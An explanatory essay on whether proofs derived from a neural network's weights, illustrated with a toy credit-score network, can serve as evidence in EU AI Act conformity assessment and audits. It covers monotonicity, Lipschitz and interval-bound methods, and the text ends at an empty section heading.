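# Guarantees Derived from a Neural Network's Weights as Evidence in AI Conformity Assessment

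## What is a guarantee read from the weights, and what is audit evidence?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the program does well on examples. Its architecture specifies how it multiplies, adds and transforms its inputs. Together, the weights and architecture determine the output for every possible input. Someone who has both can therefore sometimes prove a statement about the network's behaviour without running it, much as one can prove that the square of a real number is never negative without trying out numbers. A statement proved this way is called a weight-based guarantee.

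Regulators, auditors and notified bodies (independent organisations that carry out third-party assessments under EU law) need evidence to decide whether AI systems meet requirements, including those of the EU AI Act. Whether a proof could be part of that evidence depends on what it establishes and on what assessors accept as evidence.

### How the weights fix a function

A toy credit score is small enough to check by hand:

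f(income, debt) = 0.5·ReLU(2·income − debt) + ReLU(income − 3·debt)

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The network here has two such units and takes a weighted sum of their outputs. Income and debt have weights 2 and −1 in the first unit and 1 and −3 in the second, and the two outputs have weights 0.5 and 1 in the sum. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 20 (say, in thousands of euros) scores 0.5·60 + 1·0 = 30. With an income of 50 and the same debt, the applicant scores 40.

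Comparing those two scores is a test, and tests show the function's output only at the inputs tried. Suppose training had also produced a third unit, −5·ReLU(income − 900). Scores for incomes up to 900 would not change, but above 900 the score would fall by at least 3 for each additional unit of income. Tests on incomes up to 900 could not reveal this drop, but someone reading the weights would see the −5.

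The problem also arises in networks trained on real data. In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) trained a small network on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records from Florida that researchers use to predict reoffending. Four of its 13 features, such as the number of prior convictions, should only push the risk score up. When they varied each of the four on its own for one person in the data, the score never fell as the feature rose. But the network gave a higher risk score to an altered version of the record in which some of the four counts were lower and none was higher. The fault appeared only when several features changed together, so checking one feature at a time could not reveal it.

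### A proof from the signs of the weights

For the toy score, the corresponding property is that the score never falls when income rises and debt stays the same. Under those conditions, 2·income − debt grows because the weight on income is positive. ReLU never gives a smaller output for a larger input, so the first unit's output grows or stays the same, and multiplying it by 0.5 preserves that. The same reasoning applies to the second unit, with weights of 1 and 1. Since neither term falls, their sum does not fall. The argument does not depend on the specific values of income or debt, so the conclusion holds for all of them.

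Liu and colleagues call this reasoning sign verification, which means multiplying the weights along each path from an input to the output and checking the sign of the product. The two income paths give 2·0.5 = 1 and 1·1 = 1. The two debt paths give −0.5 and −3, so the same calculation proves that the score never rises when debt rises. Depending on which hidden units are active, one more unit of income adds 0, 1 or 2 points, and one more unit of debt subtracts at most 3.5.

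A property must be specified precisely before it can be proved. For example, "the score treats income sensibly" is too vague, but it can be specified as "for all debts, and for all incomes a ≤ b, f(a, debt) ≤ f(b, debt)", where f is the score. A method of proof is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and small errors can make a method unsound. Liu and colleagues also write their condition as a matrix product with no negative entries, and describe each entry as the product along one path. However, an entry in an ordinary matrix product is the sum over all paths from one input to one output, and this sum can hide a negative path, so the signs must be checked on each path separately. For example, the paths of ReLU(3x) + ReLU(−x) have products 3 and −1, which sum to 2, yet the function falls from 1 to 0 as x rises from −1 to 0.

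A sound method can fail to prove true claims. The function 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) equals ReLU(x) and never decreases, but sign verification cannot prove this because the function contains a negative path. Such cases are common in practice. Liu and colleagues proved four trained networks monotonic with a more powerful method that searches for the lowest slope anywhere in the domain. In one of these networks, 42,972 of 100,000 paths were negative, and in another, 113 of 400 were. An assessor should therefore treat monotonicity as unknown, not violated, when a sign check fails.

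A proved bound can also be vacuous, meaning that it is true but too loose to matter. One more unit of debt lowers an applicant's score by at most 3.5 points. A cruder calculation might give a limit of 350 points, which is also true. But if the lender only scores people whose incomes and debts lie between 0 and 100, no score exceeds 200, so a limit of 350 excludes nothing that could have happened.

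### Four kinds of claim

Statements about a network's behaviour differ in which inputs they cover, and people who report them do not always make the difference plain.

A universal claim holds for every input the architecture accepts. The toy score's monotonicity is universal, so it holds for negative incomes and debts of a trillion.

A domain claim holds for every input within stated limits. If income and debt both lie between 0 and 100, the toy score lies between 0 and 200. It is highest when income is 100 and debt is 0, because the score never falls as income rises and never rises with debt. At an income of 150 and no debt the score is 300, so the bound does not extend to applicants outside the limits. For the variant with the third unit, monotonicity in income holds as a domain claim, for incomes up to 900, but not as a universal claim. Liu and colleagues define monotonicity over a box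 with a lower and an upper limit for each feature, so their certificates are domain claims. The value of these certificates to an assessor depends on whether the box contains the operating domain, which is the set of inputs and conditions the system is meant for.

A local claim covers a small region around one particular input. For the applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 20, a change of up to 1 in either figure moves the score by at most 1.5 points. At an income of 60 and a debt of 20, where the second unit is about to become active, the same changes can raise the score by 5.5 points. Local certificates for a thousand past applicants therefore do not cover a new applicant whose figures fall outside those regions.

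An average claim concerns the mean of some quantity over a stated distribution of inputs, so it can be true even if some inputs are exceptions. Liu and colleagues steered training towards monotonicity with a penalty on downward slopes, averaged over 1,024 new random inputs at each step. They report that the original penalty always left the lowest slope in the domain slightly below zero, so networks with a tiny average violation were still not monotonic. They had to add a small safety margin to the penalty before networks passed the proof.

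Only universal and domain claims are input-independent in the sense that matters for certification. Other results can also be calculated exactly from the weights, with no test run, but they may depend on assumptions about the inputs. The average toy score, for example, depends heavily on who is assumed to apply. If incomes and debts are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 100, integrating the formula gives an average of about 34.7. If incomes are instead spread evenly between 0 and 50, the same weights give about 9.7.

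*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) defines "tensor similarity", a score from −1 to 1 for how alike two networks are, computed from the weights of a special class of networks built from multiplications. The paper calls the measure data-free. It needs no dataset, but its formula weights inputs by a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve centred on zero. A score of exactly 1 means that the two networks compute the same function on every input, up to a positive scaling factor. A score of 0.99 describes only their average similarity under that distribution, so they can still differ sharply on inputs that the distribution makes rare. The paper's objection to comparing outputs on test data is still sound, because such a comparison cannot detect a mechanism that is active only on inputs outside the test data.

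A domain claim can also be established without looking at the weights. If the lender records incomes and debts in whole units from 0 to 100, there are only 10,201 possible inputs, and the lender could run the model on all of them. Proofs become useful when there are too many inputs to run, as is the case for nearly all networks in use.

### What the proof leaves open

The monotonicity proof shows only that raising an applicant's income never lowers the score, not that it increases the score. For example, an applicant with a debt of 20 scores 0 at an income of 5 and at an income of 8. A network that gives everyone a score of 7 also satisfies the specification.

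Above all, the proof does not show whether the score predicts repayment, because the weights contain no record of what borrowers later did. In their own loan experiment, Liu and colleagues trained networks on roughly half a million loans with 28 features. They required the predicted chance of default never to rise with income, credit score or length of employment, and never to fall with past bankruptcies or the ratio of debt to income. The networks were proved to meet these requirements, but on held-out loans they were right only 65.2 per cent of the time. That was slightly better than the rival methods tested, but still wrong on about one loan in three. Liu and colleagues could learn this accuracy only from data.

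### What auditors mean by evidence

Auditors of company accounts and management systems have long had to judge when information supports a conclusion. Their standards do not cover proofs about neural networks, but the criteria apply to such proofs fairly well.

ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) define audit evidence as records, statements of fact or other information that are relevant to the audit criteria and verifiable. The audit criteria are the requirements the auditor compares the evidence against. In financial auditing, the US regulator of company auditors, the PCAOB, has a standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, which defines sufficiency as the quantity of evidence and appropriateness as its quality. Appropriateness depends on how relevant the evidence is to the assertion being examined and how reliable it is. Reliability depends on the nature and source of the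 evidence and on how the auditor obtained it. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 500* (2023), the Irish version of the international standard, defines appropriateness the same way.

Under the PCAOB's rule, the auditor needs more evidence as risk increases and less corroboration as the quality of the evidence improves, but more of the same kind of evidence cannot make up for poor quality. The toy proof does well on reliability because the PCAOB treats evidence the auditor obtains directly as more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly, and an assessor who holds the weights can multiply them along four paths in a minute, a check auditors call recalculation. Its relevance depends on the requirement. The proof bears directly on a rule that higher income must not count against an applicant, but it is irrelevant to a rule about accuracy, and further proofs about income would not change that.

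PCAOB also distinguishes three ways of choosing what to examine, which resemble ways of checking a model. An auditor can examine every item, pick specific items because they look suspicious, or draw a sample. A proof over a whole domain resembles examining every item, which PCAOB suggests where, for example, an automated procedure can cover the entire population. However, a proof covers every input for only one property, while an auditor who reads every invoice may notice any kind of irregularity. Red-teaming, in which testers hunt for inputs that make a model misbehave, resembles picking suspicious items, and PCAOB does not allow auditors to project results from such items onto the rest. Sampling has long been the norm, and the 2018 edition of the ISO guidelines explained that audit evidence should in general rest on samples because an audit has limited time and resources.

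In August, IAASB (2026), the board that writes international standards for financial audits, proposed a new definition of audit evidence and stricter requirements for evaluating relevance and reliability. According to the Australian board's summary, AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), information would become audit evidence only once the auditor has applied audit procedures to it. The proposal lists accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility as attributes of reliability, and leaves the auditor to judge which of them matter. It is not in force, but its distinction between information and evidence fits a proof rather well. When a provider hands over a certificate, which records the proved property, the exact model and the assumptions behind the proof, the certificate is information. It becomes evidence once the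 assessor has checked it, including the assumptions. PCAOB already requires this kind of check when a company relies on its own specialist. The auditor must evaluate the specialist's data, methods and significant assumptions.

### Audits, conformity assessment, models and systems

Conformity assessment is the process of demonstrating that something fulfils specified requirements, which may be legal, as under the EU AI Act. According to BSI, the British standards body, it includes testing, inspection, verification and certification, and the provider, a customer or an independent third party may carry it out. Audits in the wider sense may have other purposes. For example, a bank may audit its credit department against its own policy, or a buyer may audit a supplier. ISO's auditing guidelines cover management systems, which are the policies and processes an organisation uses to pursue its objectives.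 A proof about a network can be evidence about the product itself in a product assessment, but in a management system audit it is at most a record that the organisation followed its procedures.

The product, however, is usually a system that contains the model. The model is the function that the weights define. The system also includes whatever prepares the inputs and acts on the outputs, such as forms, databases, unit conversions, cut-off scores and staff. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson write in *Verification of the learned model* that formal verification offers "irrefutable evidence" that a model satisfies formally specified properties. They also ask that those properties be meaningful in the system that will use the model. They point out that for a self-driving car, robustness to changes in image contrast is less meaningful than robustness to changes in the weather.

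The toy score can go wrong here. Suppose the lender's software counts unused credit-card limits as debt, and card companies raise the limits of customers who earn more. When an applicant's income rises from 50 to 60, the recorded debt rises from 20 to 45, and the score drops from 40 to 37.5. The theorem about the model remains true because it compares applicants with equal debts, but the system gives this applicant a lower score for earning more.

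## What evidence does conformity assessment ask for?

A European lender that scored applicants with the toy network would have to show that its system complies with the EU AI Act, because Annex III of the Act lists judging people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. The lender would be what the Act calls the provider, meaning whoever develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under their own name. According to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, conformity assessment for a high-risk system covers the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2: risk management, data, technical documentation, logs, instructions for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The proof that the score never falls as income rises is relevant to risk management and perhaps to robustness,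 but not to whether the system keeps logs or whether a loan officer can overrule it.

Providers do not have to meet these requirements yet, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. According to the recitals, standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready for the original date of 2 August 2026. A system already in use when its date arrives is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. No provider has yet had to pass an assessment, so the role of proofs must be inferred from the wording of the law.

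### Who does the assessing

The Act has several routes, and most high-risk systems in Annex III never reach an outside assessor.

| Type of system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems (Annex III, point 1) | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| Critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services including credit, law enforcement, migration, justice (Annex III, points 2 to 8) | The provider alone |
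| Products such as medical devices, lifts and toys (Annex I, Section A) | Whoever the product's own law prescribes, with the AI Act's requirements added to that assessment |
| Aircraft, cars and, since the Omnibus, machinery (Annex I, Section B) | Whoever the sector's own rules prescribe; most of the AI Act does not apply |

The lender would therefore assess itself, and so would a company selling the police a tool to predict reoffending. Annex VI describes this procedure, called internal control. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and checks that its design process and monitoring plans match that documentation. A proof is attractive partly because a sceptical outsider can check it, but internal control involves no outsider before the system goes into use. An outsider may check later, because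 the provider must keep the documentation for ten years and demonstrate conformity if a national authority makes a reasoned request. The Commission can also move uses from points 2 to 8 to the notified-body procedure.

For products in Section A, a manufacturer may sometimes avoid third-party assessment by following harmonised standards, but only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

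The Omnibus also added a rule for systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a large language model. If such a system needs a third-party assessment, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for it, but the Commission must have notified bodies carry it out on its behalf. The rule will mostly concern biometric systems, because it excludes AI in Annex I products and biometrics is the only Annex III category that can require a third-party assessment.

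### Where a proof could enter the file

The technical documentation is the obvious place for a certificate recording a proved property. Article 11 requires this documentation to demonstrate that the system complies, and *Annex IV*, which the European Commission publishes online, lists the minimum contents. A provider may add such a certificate, and neither the annex nor the underlying articles limit the documentation to particular kinds of evidence.

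Such a certificate can support compliance with Article 9, on risk management. Providers must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, eliminate or reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible, and judge the remaining risk acceptable. The lender might list the risk that an applicant is refused a loan because of a pay rise. Training the network to be monotonic in income is a design measure against that risk, and the proof shows that the measure worked in the model.

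However, Article 9 covers reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, so the domain of the proof has to be wide enough for both. For example, the variant of the toy score with the third unit is monotonic for incomes up to 900, in thousands of euros. If a clerk types an income of 40,000 instead of 40, with a debt of 20, the score is −115,570. Such a mistake about units is easy to foresee, so the lender would have to extend the proof, or block such entries and show that the block works. The limits of the domain also belong in the instructions for use, which under Article 13 must include specifications for the input data where appropriate, along with known circumstances that may affect accuracy or robustness.

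Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. It specifically calls for measures, where appropriate, against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the AI model err. A proof that no small change to an input can flip a decision is direct evidence on this point, although a local proof covers only inputs near those examined. Some providers may not need such evidence, because a system that fulfils the essential requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as its declaration of conformity under that Act covers them.

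Proofs can also have a place in the quality management system that Article 17 requires. The provider must document its techniques for "design verification" and, as a separate item, its procedures for examination, testing and validation. A provider that does not fully apply harmonised standards must document the other means it uses to ensure compliance. Formal proof fits under design verification, and it could be one of those other means.

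### The duty to test

Providers must still test high-risk systems, and Article 9 makes no exception for properties that have been proved. Article 9(6) requires testing both to find suitable measures for managing risk and to ensure that the systems perform consistently and comply with the requirements. Under Article 9(8), providers must test a system before it goes on the market or into service, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to its purpose.

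Annex IV specifies how this duty must be documented. Point 2(g), as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, another law firm, requires the validation and testing procedures, the main characteristics of the data used, and the metrics for accuracy, robustness and potentially discriminatory impacts. It also requires test logs, as well as test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons. A file with a flawless proof but no test reports would therefore be incomplete. Under Article 15(3), the instructions for use must also declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. For a credit score, accuracy can be measured only with data on borrowers.

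I doubt that a weight-based proof counts as testing under the Act. The Act does not define testing, so a provider might argue that a proof of monotonicity is a test that meets the strictest possible threshold, zero violations. But the Act defines "testing data" as data for an independent evaluation that confirms a system's expected performance, and Annex IV requires a description of that data. A weight-based proof uses no such data. The duty to test also applies to the whole system, not just the model. When the lender's software counted unused credit-card limits as debt, an applicant's score fell from 40 to 37.5 after a pay rise, even though the theorem about the model remained true. A test of the whole system could reveal that fault, which is outside what a proof about the model covers.

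A proof can change what the provider tests. The Act leaves the provider to choose metrics and thresholds that suit the system's purpose. A lender with a checked proof that its model is monotonic in income could reasonably drop thousands of trials that vary income in the model alone, and instead test the forms, databases and conversions around it, where monotonicity could still fail.

### What a notified body may ask for and see

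When a notified body is involved, the European Commission's *Annex VII* governs the assessment. It sets out the body's powers over the technical documentation in an order that matters for proofs.

Under point 4.3 the body examines the documentation and, where relevant and necessary for its task, receives full access to the training, validation and testing data. Under point 4.4 it may require the provider to supply "further evidence" or run further tests. If the body is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate. Point 4.5 gives the body access to the trained model and its relevant parameters, which include the weights, but only on a reasoned request. The access must be necessary to assess conformity, and the body must first have exhausted all other reasonable means and found them insufficient. EU law on intellectual property and trade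 secrets still applies.

"Further evidence" is broad enough to include a proof. A notified body that doubted a robustness claim could ask the provider to prove it. The provider has the weights, so it could compute a certificate and hand it over. The body would still have to check the certificate before relying on it, and would ordinarily need access to the weights to do so.

The body's request for the weights under point 4.5 looks weak if it wants a guarantee merely because tests leave some inputs uncovered. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of robustness, and systems "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults. Neither phrase demands a result for every input, so the provider can answer that good tests are enough to verify conformity. The request looks much stronger if the provider has relied on a proof. Tests cannot confirm a statement about every input in a large domain,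 so the body can say that other means have failed to verify a claim the provider's case depends on. A provider that cites a weight-based guarantee should therefore expect to be asked for the weights, or for a secure way to check the proof without handing them over.

Point 4.5 limits what the body can demand, but it does not stop a provider from offering its weights at the start, and a small company with a small network may find that cheaper than another round of tests. When the AI Office supervises systems already on the market, it may order operators under the new Article 75a to provide access to their AI systems and explanations of them. The paragraph granting this power does not repeat the condition about exhausting other means.

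The body must also be able to judge what it receives. Article 31 requires it to have staff with knowledge of the relevant types of AI system, data and computing. The Omnibus added a list of codes that defines the scope of each body's designation. Its technology codes sort systems by kind, such as those that process structured data, those that process images and video, and generative systems. No code refers to verification methods, so a body designated for image systems may know very little about proofs even if it knows a great deal about test sets. It may subcontract the checking to a specialist, but only if the provider agrees, and it remains fully responsible for the result.

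If the system passes, the notified body issues a Union technical documentation assessment certificate. This is an official decision about a system, unlike the certificates discussed so far, which record theorems about a model. Point 4.6 requires the official certificate to contain the data needed to identify the system and any conditions for the certificate's validity. A body that relied on a proof could therefore include the proof's assumptions as conditions, such as a maximum income that the software must enforce. The official certificate lasts at most four years for Annex III systems and five for Annex I systems, after which the provider needs a reassessment. During that time, the body periodically audits the quality management system and may run additional tests.

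### When the system changes

The legal consequences of retraining a model differ from the mathematical ones. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that was not foreseen in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. Where a notified body has issued a certificate, point 4.7 of Annex VII also requires the provider to report any intended change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose. The body then decides whether to require a new assessment or issue a supplement to the certificate. The amended Article 43(3) does not apply point 4.7 to products in Annex I, Section A, so for those products the reporting of smaller changes depends on the product's own law.

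A proof covers one exact set of weights. If retraining changes the toy network's income weight from 2 to 1.9, the old proof no longer applies, although a new one takes a minute and the change may be too small to matter to a regulator. The lender could also start counting credit-card limits as debt without changing any weights. The proof would still hold, but the change could well be a substantial modification of the system. An assessor therefore cannot infer that the legal assessment is still valid because the proof is, or that the proof is still valid because the assessment is.

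The rules on planned changes offer a better use for proofs. Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn in use is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and documented it at the initial assessment. Point 2(f) of Annex IV requires that documentation to include the technical solutions that keep the system compliant through such changes. A lender could specify that the network may update itself every month within set limits, and that no update goes live until a program has proved the updated network monotonic and the network has passed the usual accuracy tests. Because the program can repeat the proof for each version, it suits this role better than a one-off expert review would. The notified body, if there were one, would assess this release procedure as well as the first model to pass it.

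### The state of the standards

Harmonised standards could settle much of this argument. Under Article 40, a system that conforms to a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. If a harmonised standard on robustness accepted formal proof as a method, a provider could follow it without persuading an assessor that proofs count.

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers the use of formal methods, which are mathematical techniques of proof, to assess the robustness of neural networks. Genorma's catalogue entry, *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*, gives its scope as how to "select, apply and manage formal methods to prove robustness properties". This is good evidence that standards bodies regard proof as a legitimate way to assess robustness. The scope covers methods but does not specify how robust a credit score or a medical device has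 to be. It is also limited to robustness, so a provider could not use the standard to assess accuracy.

The standard also carries no presumption of conformity. JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, registered a project to adopt the text unchanged. The latest step Genorma lists for the project is the close of a review on 10 January 2023, at stage 00.60, in the preliminary phase of standards work.

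JTC 21 is addressing accuracy and robustness in its draft prEN 18229, the "AI trustworthiness framework". StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, a call for experts, links the framework to five items in the Commission's request for standards: logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Of the parts whose status is clear, the logging part is the furthest along, since CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) went to the national members for enquiry in May.

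Standards catalogues disagree about which part of the AI trustworthiness framework covers accuracy and robustness. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia lists Part 2 as covering both, with a comment period that closed on 6 January 2026. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the German standards body's page for Part 2, has "Accuracy and robustness" in the title but an abstract about transparency, and StandICT.eu calls the same part "Transparency". DIN also lists a new Part 4 on accuracy and a Part 5 on robustness, both with a start date of 4 August 2026. Most likely, the committee removed accuracy and robustness from Part 2 after the comment period and restarted them as separate parts, and some catalogues kept the old title.

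If so, work on the robustness part formally began just under 16 months before the requirements start to apply to Annex III systems. The abstract of Part 4 on StandICT.eu mentions terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for accuracy, but no methods. It is therefore still open whether Part 5 will accept proofs, require tests or refer to ISO/IEC 24029-2, and people who want proofs to count still have time to influence this.

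A delay would affect which assessment route some providers can use and what others must justify themselves. Providers of biometric systems can choose self-assessment only if they have applied harmonised standards or the common specifications that the Commission may adopt when standards are late or inadequate. If neither exists, these providers must go to a notified body, so more assessments would run under Annex VII, which provides for further evidence. The lender's route would stay the same, but it would have to justify for itself why its robustness evidence is good enough.

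### General-purpose models

Conformity assessment under the Act applies only to high-risk systems, so a developer of a large language model does not take the model itself to a notified body. Article 55 applies instead to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones. These providers must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and conduct and document adversarial testing, such as red-teaming. The Omnibus left Article 55 unchanged.

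The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 2025 explains how developers can meet these duties. In its safety and security chapter, Measure 3.2 commits signatories to state-of-the-art model evaluations. Measure 5.1 lists examples of mitigations, the steps a developer takes to reduce risk. The examples include filtering a model's inputs and outputs, and techniques that provide "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" about the model's behaviour.

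This is the clearest recognition of such guarantees in the EU framework. A guarantee is listed as one of the mitigations a developer may choose, while evaluation is a separate commitment that applies whichever mitigations are chosen. Measure 5.1 also calls for mitigations to withstand adversarial pressure, including attempts to undo them by further training. A guarantee derived from the released weights no longer applies once someone retrains them, so a developer who publishes a model's weights would need further protection against retraining.

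The Code has limited legal effect. The recitals of the Omnibus state that codes of practice do not grant a presumption of conformity, although providers may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. A harmonised standard for general-purpose models would grant the presumption, as harmonised standards do for high-risk systems.

American state law is less specific about evidence. California's frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework describing, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how well mitigations work. As enacted, the law does not specify what evidence those third parties must examine, so it neither excludes a proof nor gives it any particular credit.

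### Admissible, but not sufficient

A provider can submit a proof as evidence under the AI Act. The requirements for technical documentation are open-ended, Article 17 allows for design verification, and a notified body can request further evidence in any form that helps it assess conformity. However, no provision requires a proof, and none currently gives a provider a presumption of conformity for having one.

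A guarantee derived from a network's weights cannot be sufficient for a whole conformity assessment. Even with a complete proof of robustness, the provider would still be legally required to test the system, declare its accuracy and file signed test reports. Congress or Parliament could in principle exempt proved properties, but there would still be good reason to test, because a proof about the model does not cover the whole system.

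A proof can be the main evidence for a single claim about the model. The lender, for example, could file its monotonicity proof to show that the network itself does not penalise higher incomes, and limit its tests on that point to the software around the network. How much an outsider should rely on the proof depends on who has checked it. A notified body would check it for a biometric system, if it could obtain the weights, but the lender's own staff would check it for a credit score, unless an authority later asked to see the file.

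## What can be proved about ordinary networks from their weights?

The lender could prove its network monotonic by hand because the network has two hidden units and every path from income to the score has a positive sign. Ordinary networks have thousands to billions of weights with mixed signs, so checking signs rarely proves anything about them. Researchers can instead calculate how much each layer stretches a change in its input and multiply the results, or pass ranges of possible values through the layers. They can also use a solver, a program that searches for a counterexample until it finds one or has ruled them all out.

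### Bounding the slope

A function has a Lipschitz bound of K if moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than K times that distance. The smallest such K is the Lipschitz constant, which for a ReLU network is the steepest slope anywhere. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest method, which is to bound each component and combine the bounds. The bounds of successive layers multiply. ReLU has a bound of 1 because it never moves two numbers further apart. The bound of a weight matrix is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any input.

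In the toy score, the first layer W₁ is the matrix with rows (2, −1) and (1, −3), and the second is the single row (0.5, 1). The bound takes four steps:

- Multiplying the transpose of W₁ by W₁ gives a matrix with rows (5, −5) and (−5, 10). Its larger eigenvalue is (15 + √125)/2 ≈ 13.09.
- The norm of the first layer is the square root of this, about 3.62.
- The norm of the second layer is the length of its row, √(0.5² + 1²) ≈ 1.12.
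- The product is about 4.05.

The true maximum slope is easy to find in a network this small. The score is steepest where both units are active, rising by 2 for each unit of income and falling by 3.5 for each unit of debt. The slope there is √(2² + 3.5²) ≈ 4.03, so the bound is less than half a per cent too high.

The lender can calculate this bound from the weights and a measure of distance, without any data, and it holds for every input. But the bound depends on how distance is measured. The calculation above uses straight-line distance with both figures in thousands of euros. If the lender recorded debts in single euros and rescaled the weights to match, every applicant would get the same score, but the bound would drop to about 2.5. An assessor therefore cannot interpret a Lipschitz bound without knowing the units.

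A bound on the slope also gives a guarantee about individual decisions. Suppose the lender approves scores of 25 or more. The applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 20 scores 30, which is 5 points above the cut-off, so a change in the figures of less than 5/4.05 ≈ 1.23 cannot turn the approval into a refusal. It would actually take a change of 4.47, because the score is much flatter around this applicant than at its steepest. *LiST* (2026), a paper on training such networks, describes the certified radius (here 1.23) as a provable lower bound on the true one (here 4.47). The certificate takes only a single run of the network on the input in question, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*.

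The gap between the product and the true constant can grow very quickly with depth. For example, if one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer does the reverse, each has a norm of 2 and the product is 4. But together they return every positive input unchanged, and the true constant is 1. With ten such pairs, the product is 1,048,576 and the true constant is still 1. The product is exact only if the direction each layer stretches most comes out as the direction the next layer stretches most. These directions nearly coincide in the toy score, but they need not in a network with fifty layers. Tighter methods exist, but Newhouse and colleagues note that finding the exact constant is computationally hard.

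### Passing ranges through the layers

The second method starts from a range for each input and calculates the range of each unit's output. If income and debt in the toy score are each between 0 and 100, 2·income − debt is between −100 and 200, so the first ReLU outputs 0 to 200. The second outputs 0 to 100. The score is therefore between 0 and 0.5·200 + 100 = 200, which is also its true range.

Ranges are usually looser than this because they do not reflect how the units depend on each other. A small network in Kwiatkowska and Zhang's *When to Trust AI* shows the problem. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1. Its first two units are z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and its first output is ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂). Each unit can reach 2, so the range method gives an upper limit of 2 + 3·2 = 8. But the units cannot both reach 2 at once, since z₁ does so only when x₂ is 1 and z₂ only when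 x₂ is −1, and the output never exceeds 6.

Better versions of the method carry formulas through the layers instead of numbers. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) lists intervals, zonotopes and polyhedra as suitable shapes for the sets of possible values. Zonotopes and polyhedra can record how values depend on each other. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe a version that replaces each ReLU whose sign is uncertain with straight lines above and below it. For h between −2 and 2, ReLU(h) is at most 0.5h + 1. Using this upper line for both units gives a bound of 2x₁ − x₂ + 4 on the first output, which is never more than 7. This is tighter than the earlier bound of 8 but still above the true maximum of 6.

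Whether a bound of 8 is tight enough depends on the property to be proved. Kwiatkowska and Zhang want to prove that the first output is never smaller than the second. The first output is never negative, and the second is never positive because it is minus a sum of ReLUs, so even the crudest ranges prove the claim. If the specification required the first output to stay below 6.5, neither calculation would prove it, although the output does stay below 6.5.

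The user of this method supplies the weights, an input region and a property. The result is either a proof that the property holds throughout the region or no conclusion. The region may be as large as the whole operating domain or as small as a tiny box around one photograph. A larger region generally leaves the sign of more ReLU inputs uncertain, which makes the bounds looser.

### Searching for a counterexample

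A solver can close the remaining gap by treating the on and off states of each ReLU separately. Once every state is fixed, the network is a linear formula and the problem is easy. To prove that no toy score exceeds 200 on the domain from 0 to 100, a solver would examine four cases:

- With both units on, the score is 2·income − 3.5·debt, which is at most 200.
- With only the first on, debt must be at least a third of income, and the score is at most 83.3.
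- With only the second on, income and debt must both be 0, and so is the score.
- With both off, the score is 0.

Three hundred units would give 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits. Solvers avoid checking most of them by using bounds from range propagation to determine the state of many units at once. They split only the units or input regions that remain uncertain, bound each half again, and discard every branch in which the bounds prove the property. This procedure is called branch and bound.

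The user supplies an input-output query, such as "income and debt lie between 0 and 100, and the score exceeds 200". The solver proves that no input satisfies the query, finds an input that does, or runs out of time. An input it finds is useful to an assessor because anyone can run the network on it and see the violation. A proof covers only the region in the query. Grese and Pasareanu, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, warn that standard robustness checks give guarantees only for small regions around individual points. They suggest grouping similar data points that share a label and proving the property around the centre of each group. This gives larger proved regions, and the software can check during use whether a new input falls inside one.

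### How hard the search can get

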